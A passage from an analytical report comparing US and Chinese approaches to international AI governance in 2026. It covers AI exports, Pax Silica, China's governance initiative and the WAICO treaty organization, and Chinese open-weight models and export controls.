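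The argument about competition has some weight, since large companies can afford compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. The argument from locality works for the uses of AI, because a hospital in Kenya and a school in Finland need different rules, but it works less well for frontier models. If a model trained in one country helps someone build a weapon, the victims may live in another, and their government's rules could not have applied to the developer. Kratsios also told the audience that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. American companies and regulators therefore already make decisions for foreigners, who have no vote on them. The nuclear comparison is also awkward, because countries have traded civil reactors and fuel under IAEA inspection for decades.

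Kratsios offered "AI sovereignty" as the alternative to global governance, meaning that a country owns and uses the best technology available, keeps its sensitive data at home and sets its own policies. He called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic. In practice, countries would begin by buying technology, and Kratsios made clear that he considered American products the best.

The day after the speech, the United States endorsed the summit's declaration. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The US endorsement conflicts with the speech less than it seems to, because the endorsers mostly "take note" of voluntary initiatives and recognize "industry-led voluntary measures" on security. Unlike the Paris statement,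 the text does not mention the UN dialogue or scientific panel, and the word "governance" does not appear. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

One sentence of the declaration notes a voluntary network of scientific institutions that would "pool AI research capabilities across regions". Its members would be research institutions that want to use AI in science, and the sentence does not mention frontier models, weights or chips. Washington's endorsement is evidence of little more than that it will tolerate scientific collaboration in a text it likes.

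### What a partner can buy

An executive order issued alongside the Action Plan in July 2025 set up the AI exports programme. The Commerce Department invites companies to form consortia that each propose a full package for foreign buyers. Proposals must comply with US export law, as Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* notes. The consortia that Commerce selects get government help to win customers.

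Federal help for AI exports includes finance from the Export-Import Bank and two other agencies, according to *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. The paper says the help may also include diplomatic pressure against burdensome regulation in the buyer's country. The Commerce Department opened the programme's first call for proposals on 1 April 2026 and closed it on 30 June.

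In New Delhi Kratsios added several schemes for poorer buyers and for countries that want their own AI industry. A National Champions Initiative would integrate local companies into the American AI stack. New lending programmes, including a World Bank fund, would help developing countries pay. A Tech Prosperity Corps, run by the Peace Corps, would send volunteers to help public services use what their governments had bought.

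Kratsios summed up the infrastructure bargain as "They build it; it's yours." That may be true of a data centre, but the offer looks different when judged on the five matters that members of a pooled project would have to settle.

| Matter | What a partner can get | What stays with the United States or its companies |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Data centres on its own soil, and loans to pay for them | The power to license the chips |
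| Know-how | Help with installing, adapting and running the systems | The methods for training frontier models |
| Weights | Open models to download and adapt | The weights of the leading closed models |
| Benefits | Use of the technology, and business for local firms | Most of the sales income |
| Decision rights | Its own rules at home, perhaps over American objections | What to train, when to release it and to whom |

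In a June 2026 dispute, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models at the time, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreigners, including those living in the United States, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The order, as reported, made no exception for allies. The department had warned that the models might fall into the wrong hands, and a State Department representative said that American dominance and the protection of critical technology were compatible aims.

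The case may not be typical, because the administration was already openly quarreling with Anthropic and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic announced a successor, Fable 5.2, in November 2026 and described it as generally available. Still, Washington had ended foreign customers' access to a frontier model without their governments having any part in the decision.

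### Pax Silica

The exports programme sells the stack, and Pax Silica is meant to secure the minerals, energy, chips, factories and shipping that go into it. The State Department launched the group on 12 December 2025. The first signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and by August 2026 there were 25 (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had joined by late January (Hudson Institute, 2026). India, Germany and the Netherlands are also members, and the European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). China is not a member, and most observers see the group as a response to Chinese strength in minerals and manufacturing.

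The founding declaration, in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, is a statement of intentions and provides for no secretariat, vote or inspection. Members "encourage efforts to partner" along the whole supply chain and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They want to coordinate how they keep sensitive technology away from "countries or entities of concern". They also want networks and data centres that such countries do not control.

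The declaration lists "frontier foundation models" among its subjects for partnership. This is the closest the administration has come, in a text with other governments, to the idea of working together on frontier AI. But the declaration specifies no project, funding or sharing terms for this work, and it relies on private companies to do it.

Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which the United States also makes separate agreements with each partner. This favours the United States, because partners that bargain one at a time have less influence than they would as a bloc. Some could still bargain hard, such as the Netherlands, the only source of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Bean supports the initiative but saw few tangible results by mid-2026. These were a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to speed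 shipments through Panama. A 40,000-acre industrial park in the Philippines still lacked final agreements with companies. Bean also cites critics who find it odd that Canada and Mexico are not included.

At the group's second summit, in June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate text on regulation and cooperation, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which is on the website of Japan's foreign ministry. The signatories plan joint research on energy, minerals, skills and semiconductors, but not on models, which come up in a separate passage on private industry. There, governments promise to help companies form partnerships and obtain compute. They might also export an AI stack together.

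The same statement loosely commits its signatories to a "pro-growth regulatory environment". So four months after Kratsios rejected global governance, his government was asking dozens of others to agree to regulate AI lightly. The administration will coordinate policy with other countries when it sets the agenda and no institution can enforce the result.

### Helberg's opening on "real-world harms"

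Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, runs Pax Silica. At an Atlantic Council event at the start of June 2026, he said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He also said the administration was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The aim would be to identify "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination". The administration had not yet decided what to do, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*.

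Little can be concluded from this remark, because the official was discussing an unfinished debate and talking about partners, not China. His choice of examples is more informative. All three are harms that people can do with AI or that computer systems can suffer now, and none involves loss of control. The National reported that at the Pax Silica summit on 25 June, Helberg again described danger as a matter of critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, and urged governments to see AI mainly "through the lens of opportunity".

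Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily let the government review new models for cybersecurity and national security risks before release. By then the administration was treating frontier models as a possible domestic danger, but it still refused to discuss common international rules for them.

### Four statements in autumn 2026

On 14 September 2026, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press (September 2026). Later that month, he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up the incident channel.

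According to the Washington Examiner (October 2026), Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters (November 2026) reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg (November 2026) reported.

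This sequence shows a change of policy. Within three weeks of the "hoax" remark, the government had a new AI body under one of its most senior security officials and had promised Beijing things that appear nowhere in the Action Plan. If Trump objects to guardrails because they could let China pull ahead, his remark about them also implies, though he did not say so, that limits would go a long way towards meeting his objection if they bound both countries equally and each could verify them. Vance and Kratsios had objected to international rules in principle, and a better-designed treaty could not satisfy that objection.

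Some evidence suggests that only the administration's tone changed. The last statement, the one addressed to foreign governments, could have come from Vance's speech in Paris. Careful management of "bad elements" is compatible with everything the administration had already done, since the voluntary reviews date from June, three months before Trump called the fears a hoax. An intelligence director is also unlikely to write rules for companies, and a task force under one may spend more time on China's AI than on America's. None of the four statements withdrew the Action Plan or NSPM-11, which bind officials in a way that a president's remarks do not.

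Apart from the agreement with Beijing, the evidence fits a change of tone better. Trump became more willing to admit that AI is dangerous, but on 19 November he opposed international regulation as broadly as his officials had at any time since Paris. The agreement is an exception because a dialogue and a warning line are commitments to another government, however small. They belong to the two lowest degrees of international control, and neither requires an American company to change what it builds. Trump's condition about China leaves room for more, but he did not propose a limit that both countries would accept in any of the four statements.

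## What does China propose through the UN and its own organization?

Since October 2023 China has called for what Kratsios rejects, global governance of AI with the United Nations at its centre. In July 2026 it founded an intergovernmental organization for AI in Shanghai. In its texts, China says that every country should be free to develop AI and that no country should use export restrictions or closed alliances to stop another. The texts are much less demanding about limits on AI, and none of the main ones would let an outside body check what a laboratory in China or anywhere else is building.

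### The eleven points of October 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's ambassador to the UN sent it to the Secretary-General within a week, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The full text, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), contains eleven points.

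| Point | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| 1. People first | AI that serves human well-being and helps with problems such as climate change |
| 2. Sovereignty | Suppliers that obey local law abroad, and no use of AI to interfere in other countries |
| 3. AI for good | Joint work against misuse by terrorists and criminals, and prudence about military AI |
| 4. Equality | Equal rights to develop and use AI, without exclusive groups or coercive trade measures |
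| 5. Testing | Tests and rules that depend on the level of risk, and AI that stays under human control |
| 6. Privacy | Laws that protect personal data |
| 7. Fairness | No discrimination in data, algorithms or products |
| 8. Ethics | Ethical guidelines, reviews and clear responsibility |
| 9. Participation | Gradual progress by consensus, with respect for national differences |
| 10. Technical tools | AI that helps prevent the risks of AI |
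| 11. Developing countries | More voice and more help for them, and UN discussions about an institution to govern AI |

Two weeks later at Bletchley Park, Wu Zhaohui repeated the fourth point's line about equal rights almost word for word. That point's phrase "unilateral coercive measures" is Beijing's usual term for American sanctions and export controls, though the text doesn't mention the United States. Washington had tightened its chip rules the day before Xi spoke, but Xi had presumably planned the announcement well before that, so it was probably not a reply.

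In the Initiative, an equal right to develop AI mainly means a right not to be obstructed. The United States would have to stop withholding chips, but no state would have to hand over a frontier model or give another state a say in training one. The fourth point does call for sharing knowledge and for open-source technology, but without specifying which technology or who must publish it.

The second point protects a government's authority over AI inside its borders. A foreign company that sells a chatbot in China would have to follow Chinese law, including its rules on political content. States could still consent to inspections by treaty, as they do with the IAEA, but the Initiative doesn't propose this. Kratsios also built his case on sovereignty, but he uses it to argue against global governance, while Beijing presents it as the foundation of such governance.

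The Initiative's fifth point comes closest to international control of frontier AI. It proposes a testing system based on risk levels, under which, for example, a model that could help design a weapon would face stricter tests than one that recommends films. The Initiative asks developers to make AI that others can review, monitor and trace, and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". It gives no threshold for the higher risk levels and no consequence for a model that fails. It also doesn't specify whether a national or an international regulator would run the tests.

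China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" about creating a body to govern AI, but it doesn't propose creating one or describe what powers it would have. In the ninth point, China also states a preference for consensus. If every major decision needed consensus, the United States or China could block any rule it disliked. That would make the institution easier for both to join, but it would also make strict limits very hard to pass.

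### What the two Shanghai texts added

The next two texts came from the World AI Conference, a trade fair and diplomatic meeting that Shanghai hosts every July. The Shanghai Declaration of 4 July 2024 called the UN the main channel for AI governance. It asked for voluntary industry codes of conduct and a fairer distribution of AI infrastructure. It also answered the question about testing that the Initiative had left open. It encouraged countries to set up their own systems of tests by risk level, in light of their national conditions, which would leave Chinese regulators to judge Chinese models.

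A longer text followed on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own AI Action Plan. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by describing AI as a possible "international public good". Most of the plan's 13 points are about spreading the technology: innovation, uses in industry, computing infrastructure, open ecosystems, data, energy, adoption by public services, and training for developing countries. Of the rest, one is about safety, and the others concern technical standards, the role of the UN, and the participation of companies and researchers.

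That point goes further than the Initiative in practical terms by proposing that countries share information about AI threats and develop ways to respond to emergencies, alongside the familiar tests by risk level. This is close to the second degree of international control, in which countries warn each other of incidents. China proposed it in writing 14 months before the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up their incident channel. The plan also supports the UN's scientific panel and its global dialogue on AI governance, and assigns work on standards to established bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. American officials could accept much of this on technical grounds, though not the role it gives the UN.

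The conference issued both texts, but neither is binding, and no state took on obligations by attending. They are good evidence of what Beijing wants other countries to hear, but weaker evidence of what it would accept in a negotiation.

### From a proposal to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at the opening of the 2025 conference, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). In the same speech, he warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the idea at the November 2025 summit of Pacific economies in South Korea, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

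Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the organization's founding agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), reports that 29 countries signed that day and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Russia sent a senior Kremlin official, and Pakistan and Laos sent their foreign ministers. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

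SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, lists 37 WAICO members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (the list includes Russia there), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. None belongs to the G7 or the European Union. India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also absent, although all have serious AI ambitions and good reasons to maintain friendly relations with Beijing.

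WAICO's membership extends beyond China's political allies, though, and includes Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya. Kenya also belongs to the testing network that the Biden administration launched. SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's land and people. By ordinary population figures, their share of the world's people is closer to two-fifths, and more than 40% of those people live in China.

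China's legislature approved the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 6 November 2026, in a decision printed in Beijing Daily as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Kazakov's report for Russian state television, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

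Ratification gives WAICO a stronger legal basis than anything else China has proposed on AI. A treaty with a headquarters in Shanghai is harder for a later leader to drop than a slogan. However, Guo was still talking about preparations and getting the organization running, so by late 2026 it had a legal text and many members but not much of a working institution.

### What WAICO can and cannot do

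According to SESEC's summary of the agreement, any state may join. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers, and create subsidiary bodies and working groups.

It is less clear who will control the Council. According to state television's account, carried in Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), the agreement covers decision-making procedures, and members will follow the principles of sovereign equality and consultation. That suggests one vote per country or decisions by consensus, but neither this account nor SESEC's gives the voting rule or explains how members will pay for the organization. Funding could matter more than votes, because if the host covers most of the budget, formal equality will give small members little influence over which projects the Council chooses.

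Chinese state television listed three tasks for WAICO. The first is to help developing countries build AI abilities through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. The second is to match countries that need AI services with suppliers, and to promote "AI+", Beijing's name for its campaign to spread AI through the whole economy. The third is to support the UN and its development goals. The RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, also includes technical standards and compatibility between systems among WAICO's functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

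On any of these descriptions, WAICO cannot inspect a laboratory, license a model or run a frontier AI project. Yicai's report calls it a platform for exchange and cooperation, and assures members that joining will not place unnecessary constraints on their AI development. Set against the six degrees of international control, its announced functions look like this:

| Degree | What WAICO offers |
|---|---|
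| Dialogue | Policy exchanges among members |
| Warning of incidents | Nothing announced |
| Common standards and tests | Work on shared technical standards, but no announced tests of frontier models |
| Verified limits | Nothing announced |
| Licensing or inspection | Nothing announced |
| Pooling | Joint research and open-source projects, with no shared frontier model |

The Council can create new bodies, so the organization has some room to grow. An opinion article by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) described a "rapid response unit", an "equity adjustment mechanism" and a technology-sharing platform as parts of the proposed structure. The first two have not appeared in official accounts of the signed agreement, but members could reconsider them. A response unit could usefully warn dozens of governments about, for example, a model that was helping criminals break into hospital computer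 systems, but it could not make the developer withdraw the model.

Joint research is the listed activity closest to pooling. It could range from a shared crop-disease dataset to a large common model. The official descriptions place it under capacity building, alongside policy exchanges and personnel training, and do not mention common data centres, custody of model weights or votes on what to train. Brazil and Indonesia gain a seat in an organization that discusses AI, but no rights over the next model from a company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

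### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi opened the 2026 conference the day after the signing. Li had opened the previous two, so the change of speaker was a sign of how important the new organization was to the leadership. Xi presented WAICO as part of a fairer system of global AI governance and said that AI should be people-centred, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

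On safety, Xi said that China would balance development with security and keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), he listed laws, regulations, policy frameworks, application standards and ethical guidelines as the means, all of which a government can adopt at home. He treated control over AI as a duty of each state, much as the Shanghai Declaration had, and gave WAICO no role in checking whether states fulfill it.

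The speech can be taken seriously as a commitment to the organization because the ratification followed within four months. But its language on frontier risks was too general for a negotiator to learn much from it. "Controllable" can describe a model that obeys its operators, a model that avoids forbidden political topics, or an industry that the state can supervise. A laboratory could do well on one of these and badly on another.

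### Shared rules, influence, or relief from American controls?

One can read all this as a sincere attempt to write common rules. Beijing has kept to the same themes for three years and has now accepted a treaty that any country may join. Its standards work could also be useful. If members agreed on how to test a medical model, for example, a hospital in Zambia would not need to invent its own method.

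China's proposals would require no sacrifice from China. A government that badly wanted common rules for frontier AI could offer to notify others of its largest training runs, or invite foreign experts to test a domestic model before release, but China's main texts contain neither offer. They call for restraint mostly from countries that withhold technology, which at present chiefly means the United States. The Biden administration also tended to promote international norms that resembled its own, so this doesn't prove bad faith, but it limits how much China's consistent language can show about its intentions.

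There is stronger evidence that China is seeking influence in developing countries, which diplomats call the Global South. Capacity building comes first among WAICO's tasks, and in November Guo described its focus as practical cooperation for those countries. By matching supply and demand, WAICO would also bring Chinese companies new customers. In that respect it is more like the American AI exports programme than the IAEA, although the American programme openly sells one country's products. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road and leaves open whether members will adopt standards led by China.

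Strong Chinese models make the offer more attractive. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), just before the 2026 conference. The British think tank Chatham House argues in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) that Beijing's bid to lead on governance would win little support without models that people around the world want to use. A minister choosing between two suppliers may well care more about a model's price and quality than about the principles in the founding agreement.

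European analysts at CEIAS, an institute for Asian studies, disagree about how much this influence amounts to. One contributor to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* calls China's leadership bid "more aspirational than impactful" so far, but regards Serbia's membership as a wake-up call for Europe. Another doubts that norm-setting is the right starting point for understanding WAICO. The organization's list of tasks supports that doubt, since training and trade appear well before rules.

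A third possibility is that China wants to weaken American export controls. The fourth point of the 2023 Initiative attacks them without naming them. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* relays a Chinese research institute's contrast between an inclusive path anchored in WAICO and an American one built on export controls and exclusive groups. The Asia Society's conference report, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, includes a safety argument that also favors looser controls, which is that laboratories short of computing power have less of it left for testing. That argument has some force, because testing a large model thoroughly takes many chips. But a laboratory could equally use extra chips to train a stronger model, so the argument would be more persuasive if Beijing offered to let outsiders confirm that the chips went to testing.

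WAICO is poorly suited to ending US export controls, because it has no authority over American licences and its members do not make the advanced chips that Washington restricts. It could help indirectly by making the controls look illegitimate and by widening the market for Chinese AI. But the organization doesn't ask members to choose sides. Chinese state television said that joining would not affect members' cooperation with third parties, so Kenya remains free to test models with Britain, and Indonesia to buy Nvidia chips. China would probably have asked for more loyalty if its main aim were an anti-American bloc.

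China's pursuit of influence in developing countries explains most of WAICO's design, and its opposition to export controls explains much of the Initiative's language. China also wants common technical standards. None of these three aims requires it to accept an outside check on its frontier AI.

### Does WAICO compete with the United Nations?

In 2023 China supported discussions on a governing institution "within the United Nations framework". The organization it set up in 2026 is independent, and Caixin Global describes it as outside the UN system. China also calls the UN the main channel for AI governance, so critics can fairly ask why it set up a separate organization.

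China says that WAICO and the UN complement each other. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter. One of WAICO's three tasks is to help the UN play a larger part, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact, the set of digital commitments that UN members adopted in 2024. CGTN had called the plan "complementary, not contradictory" a year earlier.

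Guterres's attendance at the founding ceremony in Shanghai partly supports that answer, since he would hardly have welcomed the organization this way if he had seen it as an attempt to replace the UN's own work on AI. But a Secretary-General's attendance is a diplomatic courtesy and gives WAICO no UN mandate. The agreement also did not settle how WAICO and the UN would work together. State television said only that members would explore cooperation with the UN and other bodies.

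Some competition between WAICO and the UN dialogue seems likely, even if nobody intends it. Both offer governments a place to exchange policies on AI, and many WAICO members have only a few officials who understand the subject. If those officials spend their time in Shanghai, they will have less for Geneva or New York. An independent organization also has advantages for Beijing over a UN agency, because China could settle the founding text with willing partners, choose the host city and avoid a long negotiation with Washington. SESEC sees WAICO as the product of years of Chinese effort to shape an "alternative governance architecture", and notes that a World Data Organization in Beijing came before it.

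WAICO's larger weakness is that it cannot currently govern frontier AI, because the United States is not a member. The testing network launched under Biden, in turn, leaves out China. Tsinghua CISS (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has asked whether the two powers could engage with each other through WAICO. The rules would allow it, since any state can join and the Council can admit observers. But the US administration rejects global governance altogether and is unlikely to apply, and the two governments have so far preferred to deal with each other directly on frontier risks.

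### Loss of control, weapons and China's own developers

Chinese texts briefly address the danger that people might lose control of AI. The Initiative's phrase about human control dates from 2023, before Bletchley, and the Shanghai Declaration repeats the idea as human decision-making and supervision. A safety framework that a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025 as domestic guidance more explicitly treats loss of control as a risk to prevent. The texts China addresses to other countries mention the subject in a phrase or a sentence, and don't describe how an AI system might escape control or what governments should do if one did.

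Chinese regulators' daily work may explain the brevity. According to the Asia Society, Chinese authorities still concentrate on information security and on keeping AI output within state content rules, and pay less attention to catastrophic misuse or to systems that might escape human control. The report concludes that proposals framed around loss of control are unlikely to win support in China, and that joint work against people who would use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks has better prospects. Helberg's examples of "real-world harms" were also mostly about misuse, so misuse may be where the two governments' stated concerns overlap most.

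The Initiative has one sentence on military AI, which calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible. China published a separate position paper on military AI in 2021, but the subject is missing from the 13 points of the 2025 plan and from the tasks announced for WAICO. These texts do not prohibit any weapon, use or level of autonomy. The understanding between Biden and Xi about human control over nuclear weapons is short but more specific than anything in them.

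The texts also contain no binding limit on China's own developers. Beijing regulates its companies, and a Chinese firm must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration before offering a chatbot to the public. But the state can change those rules as it likes, and foreign governments have no right to see the results. The Initiative's request that AI be open to review and monitoring could become the basis for something stronger if China accepted foreign reviewers. At present, a Chinese company could train a model far beyond today's frontier without telling any other country, and this would not violate anything Beijing has proposed at the UN or announced for WAICO.

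## How far does China's call for open sharing go?

Chinese officials have promised other countries places on training courses, finished AI products and help with using them. Chinese companies have gone further by publishing the weights of some very capable models. But neither the government nor the companies have offered foreigners the methods for training the next frontier model or a vote on what it should be. In 2026 Beijing also began deciding more formally which AI technology may leave the country, although its draft rules are lenient towards open weights.

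### What officials have promised

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the phrase "open source and openness" to China's 2017 national AI plan, where it meant sharing software and technical advances across industries. Premier Li Qiang told the July 2025 conference in Shanghai that China was willing to share its development experience and products with other countries, particularly those in the Global South. A year later, Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026).

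Xi also made measurable pledges. China will give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. It will also develop centres for AI applications with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese AI-based weather-warning system.

The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year. Divided evenly among the 130 or so developing countries in the G77 group at the UN, that is seven or eight places each a year. That could make a real difference to a ministry with two people who understand AI, but it would not staff a frontier laboratory. MAZU is a finished product, so a government can use it to issue storm warnings without learning how to build a large model. The application centres, as their name suggests, are for using AI.

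Li's offer to share "development experience" is the vaguest of these and could include training methods, but neither Li nor Xi has said that it does.

In October 2026 a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that China would give "more convenience and support" to technology exports that WAICO members need for capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. This promise comes closer to covering know-how, because it concerns technology itself and so could include a training method as well as a product. However, it only makes the paperwork easier for Chinese owners who already want to export, and it doesn't oblige anyone to share.

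### Who decides that Chinese models are open?

The models Chinese companies have released are worth much more than the official pledges. DeepSeek's V4 performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on many tasks, according to the news digest *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (ETO, 2026), and anyone with enough hardware can run it.

The companies have commercial reasons to release their models openly. Many Chinese developers kept their models open to gain users, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Webster adds that open releases bring attention, which helps a start-up find investors and staff. Chinese companies are also short of advanced chips, so they struggle to serve customers while training their next models. Open models ease that problem because customers can run them on their own machines.

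The Chinese state encourages open AI development. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), whose chairman is a critic of Chinese AI, says the State Council has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee also says state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute help developers survive heavy losses. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on China, likewise finds "sustained state support" behind the Chinese focus on open development.

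Beijing encourages companies to release models openly, but there is little sign that it orders them to publish particular ones. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all keep some of their models closed, which would be odd if Beijing required openness. Webster points out, though, that the government could certainly stop a release, by legal or other means. Officials must therefore have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 acceptable.

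So the state encouraged and allowed these releases, but the companies probably made the decisions. Neither has promised foreign users that the next model will be open. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the House committee.

### What Beijing keeps at home

Several measures in 2026 made it harder for AI companies and their staff to leave China. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes most of them. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. New rules in early June tightened control over foreign deals that involve Chinese technology or data. Officials were investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken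 export law. According to a separate Straits Times headline, China has extended travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms.

These measures mainly protect know-how, which a foreign buyer can acquire by taking over a company or hiring its engineers. They have little effect on model weights that companies have already put online.

In June and early July, China's Commerce Ministry led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones, three people told Reuters. One said officials had also discussed treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law. Two said the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity professionals, and about the chance that Washington would use it against China.

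Chinese legal scholars had proposed a tiered system in May. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source tools, while more advanced technology would face a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, but the proposal was not policy.

Xi's call for open source came nine days after the Reuters report, and some observers took it as Beijing's decision. Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point was that AI must be secure and controllable. In August, Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

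The government partly answered this question on 16 October, when its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of export controls (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts others by requiring a licence. According to Chinese state media and the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, a technology's treatment depends heavily on how it leaves the country.

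| How the technology would leave China | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| It is already public, through open source or a published paper | No control |
| Foreigners use a model through an app, a website or a programming interface | No control |
| A company publishes restricted technology as open source | Near-automatic licence |
| A company exports restricted technology for joint research that uses foreign resources | Near-automatic licence |
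| A company installs a restricted model on servers abroad | Licence, near-automatic on the company's own cloud |
| A company exports a model trained on "core data", a defence agent or a generator of malicious code | Ban |

"Core data" is the Chinese legal category for the data most important to national security. Models of any size trained on the next category, "important data", would need a licence, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover agents that serve critical information infrastructure or core government work.

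This is much milder than what officials had discussed in the summer. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export, and the controls it described depend on a model's data and uses, with no general cut-off for the most capable models. The line on joint research is the most relevant to pooling, since it would let a Chinese laboratory take restricted technology into a foreign partnership with very little delay. But it leaves the terms to the companies, and the reference to foreign resources suggests Beijing is thinking of what Chinese researchers can gain abroad. The draft is similarly lenient on data centres that Chinese companies build and operate in other countries, where the Chinese company would control the machines.

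The draft is hard to reconcile with Xi's July speech, in which he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Three months later, the Commerce Ministry cited national security to justify new export controls. The ministry said the revision follows international practice and targets no country. Its case is reasonable for malicious code, because a tool that attacks power grids is dangerous to everyone. The restrictions on data and foreign takeovers look more like ordinary protection of a national asset.

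Companies must register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement until the final catalogue takes effect. Registration also applies when a foreigner takes control of the technology's Chinese owner. Within a week, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", Stan reported. The companies did not immediately comment. If the account's wording is accurate, Chinese companies are starting to need permission to publish weights. Permission may be nearly automatic today, but the ministry will know about releases in advance and could refuse one later.

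Cyberattacks seem the most likely reason for a refusal. In July, according to Webster, American and British government testers rated recent Chinese models as significantly behind in cyber abilities. But the House committee says an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which its maker had considered too dangerous for general release in the spring. The committee also cites a US government finding that the Z.ai model was the most cyber-capable open model released to date.

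The October draft would ban using AI to generate malicious code and restrict AI tools that search for vulnerabilities. It is unclear how these rules would apply to a general-purpose model that can do both. The draft could stop a Chinese company from publishing its best model if interpreted strictly, but would cover only specialized hacking tools if interpreted loosely.

### GLM-5.3 and the five matters

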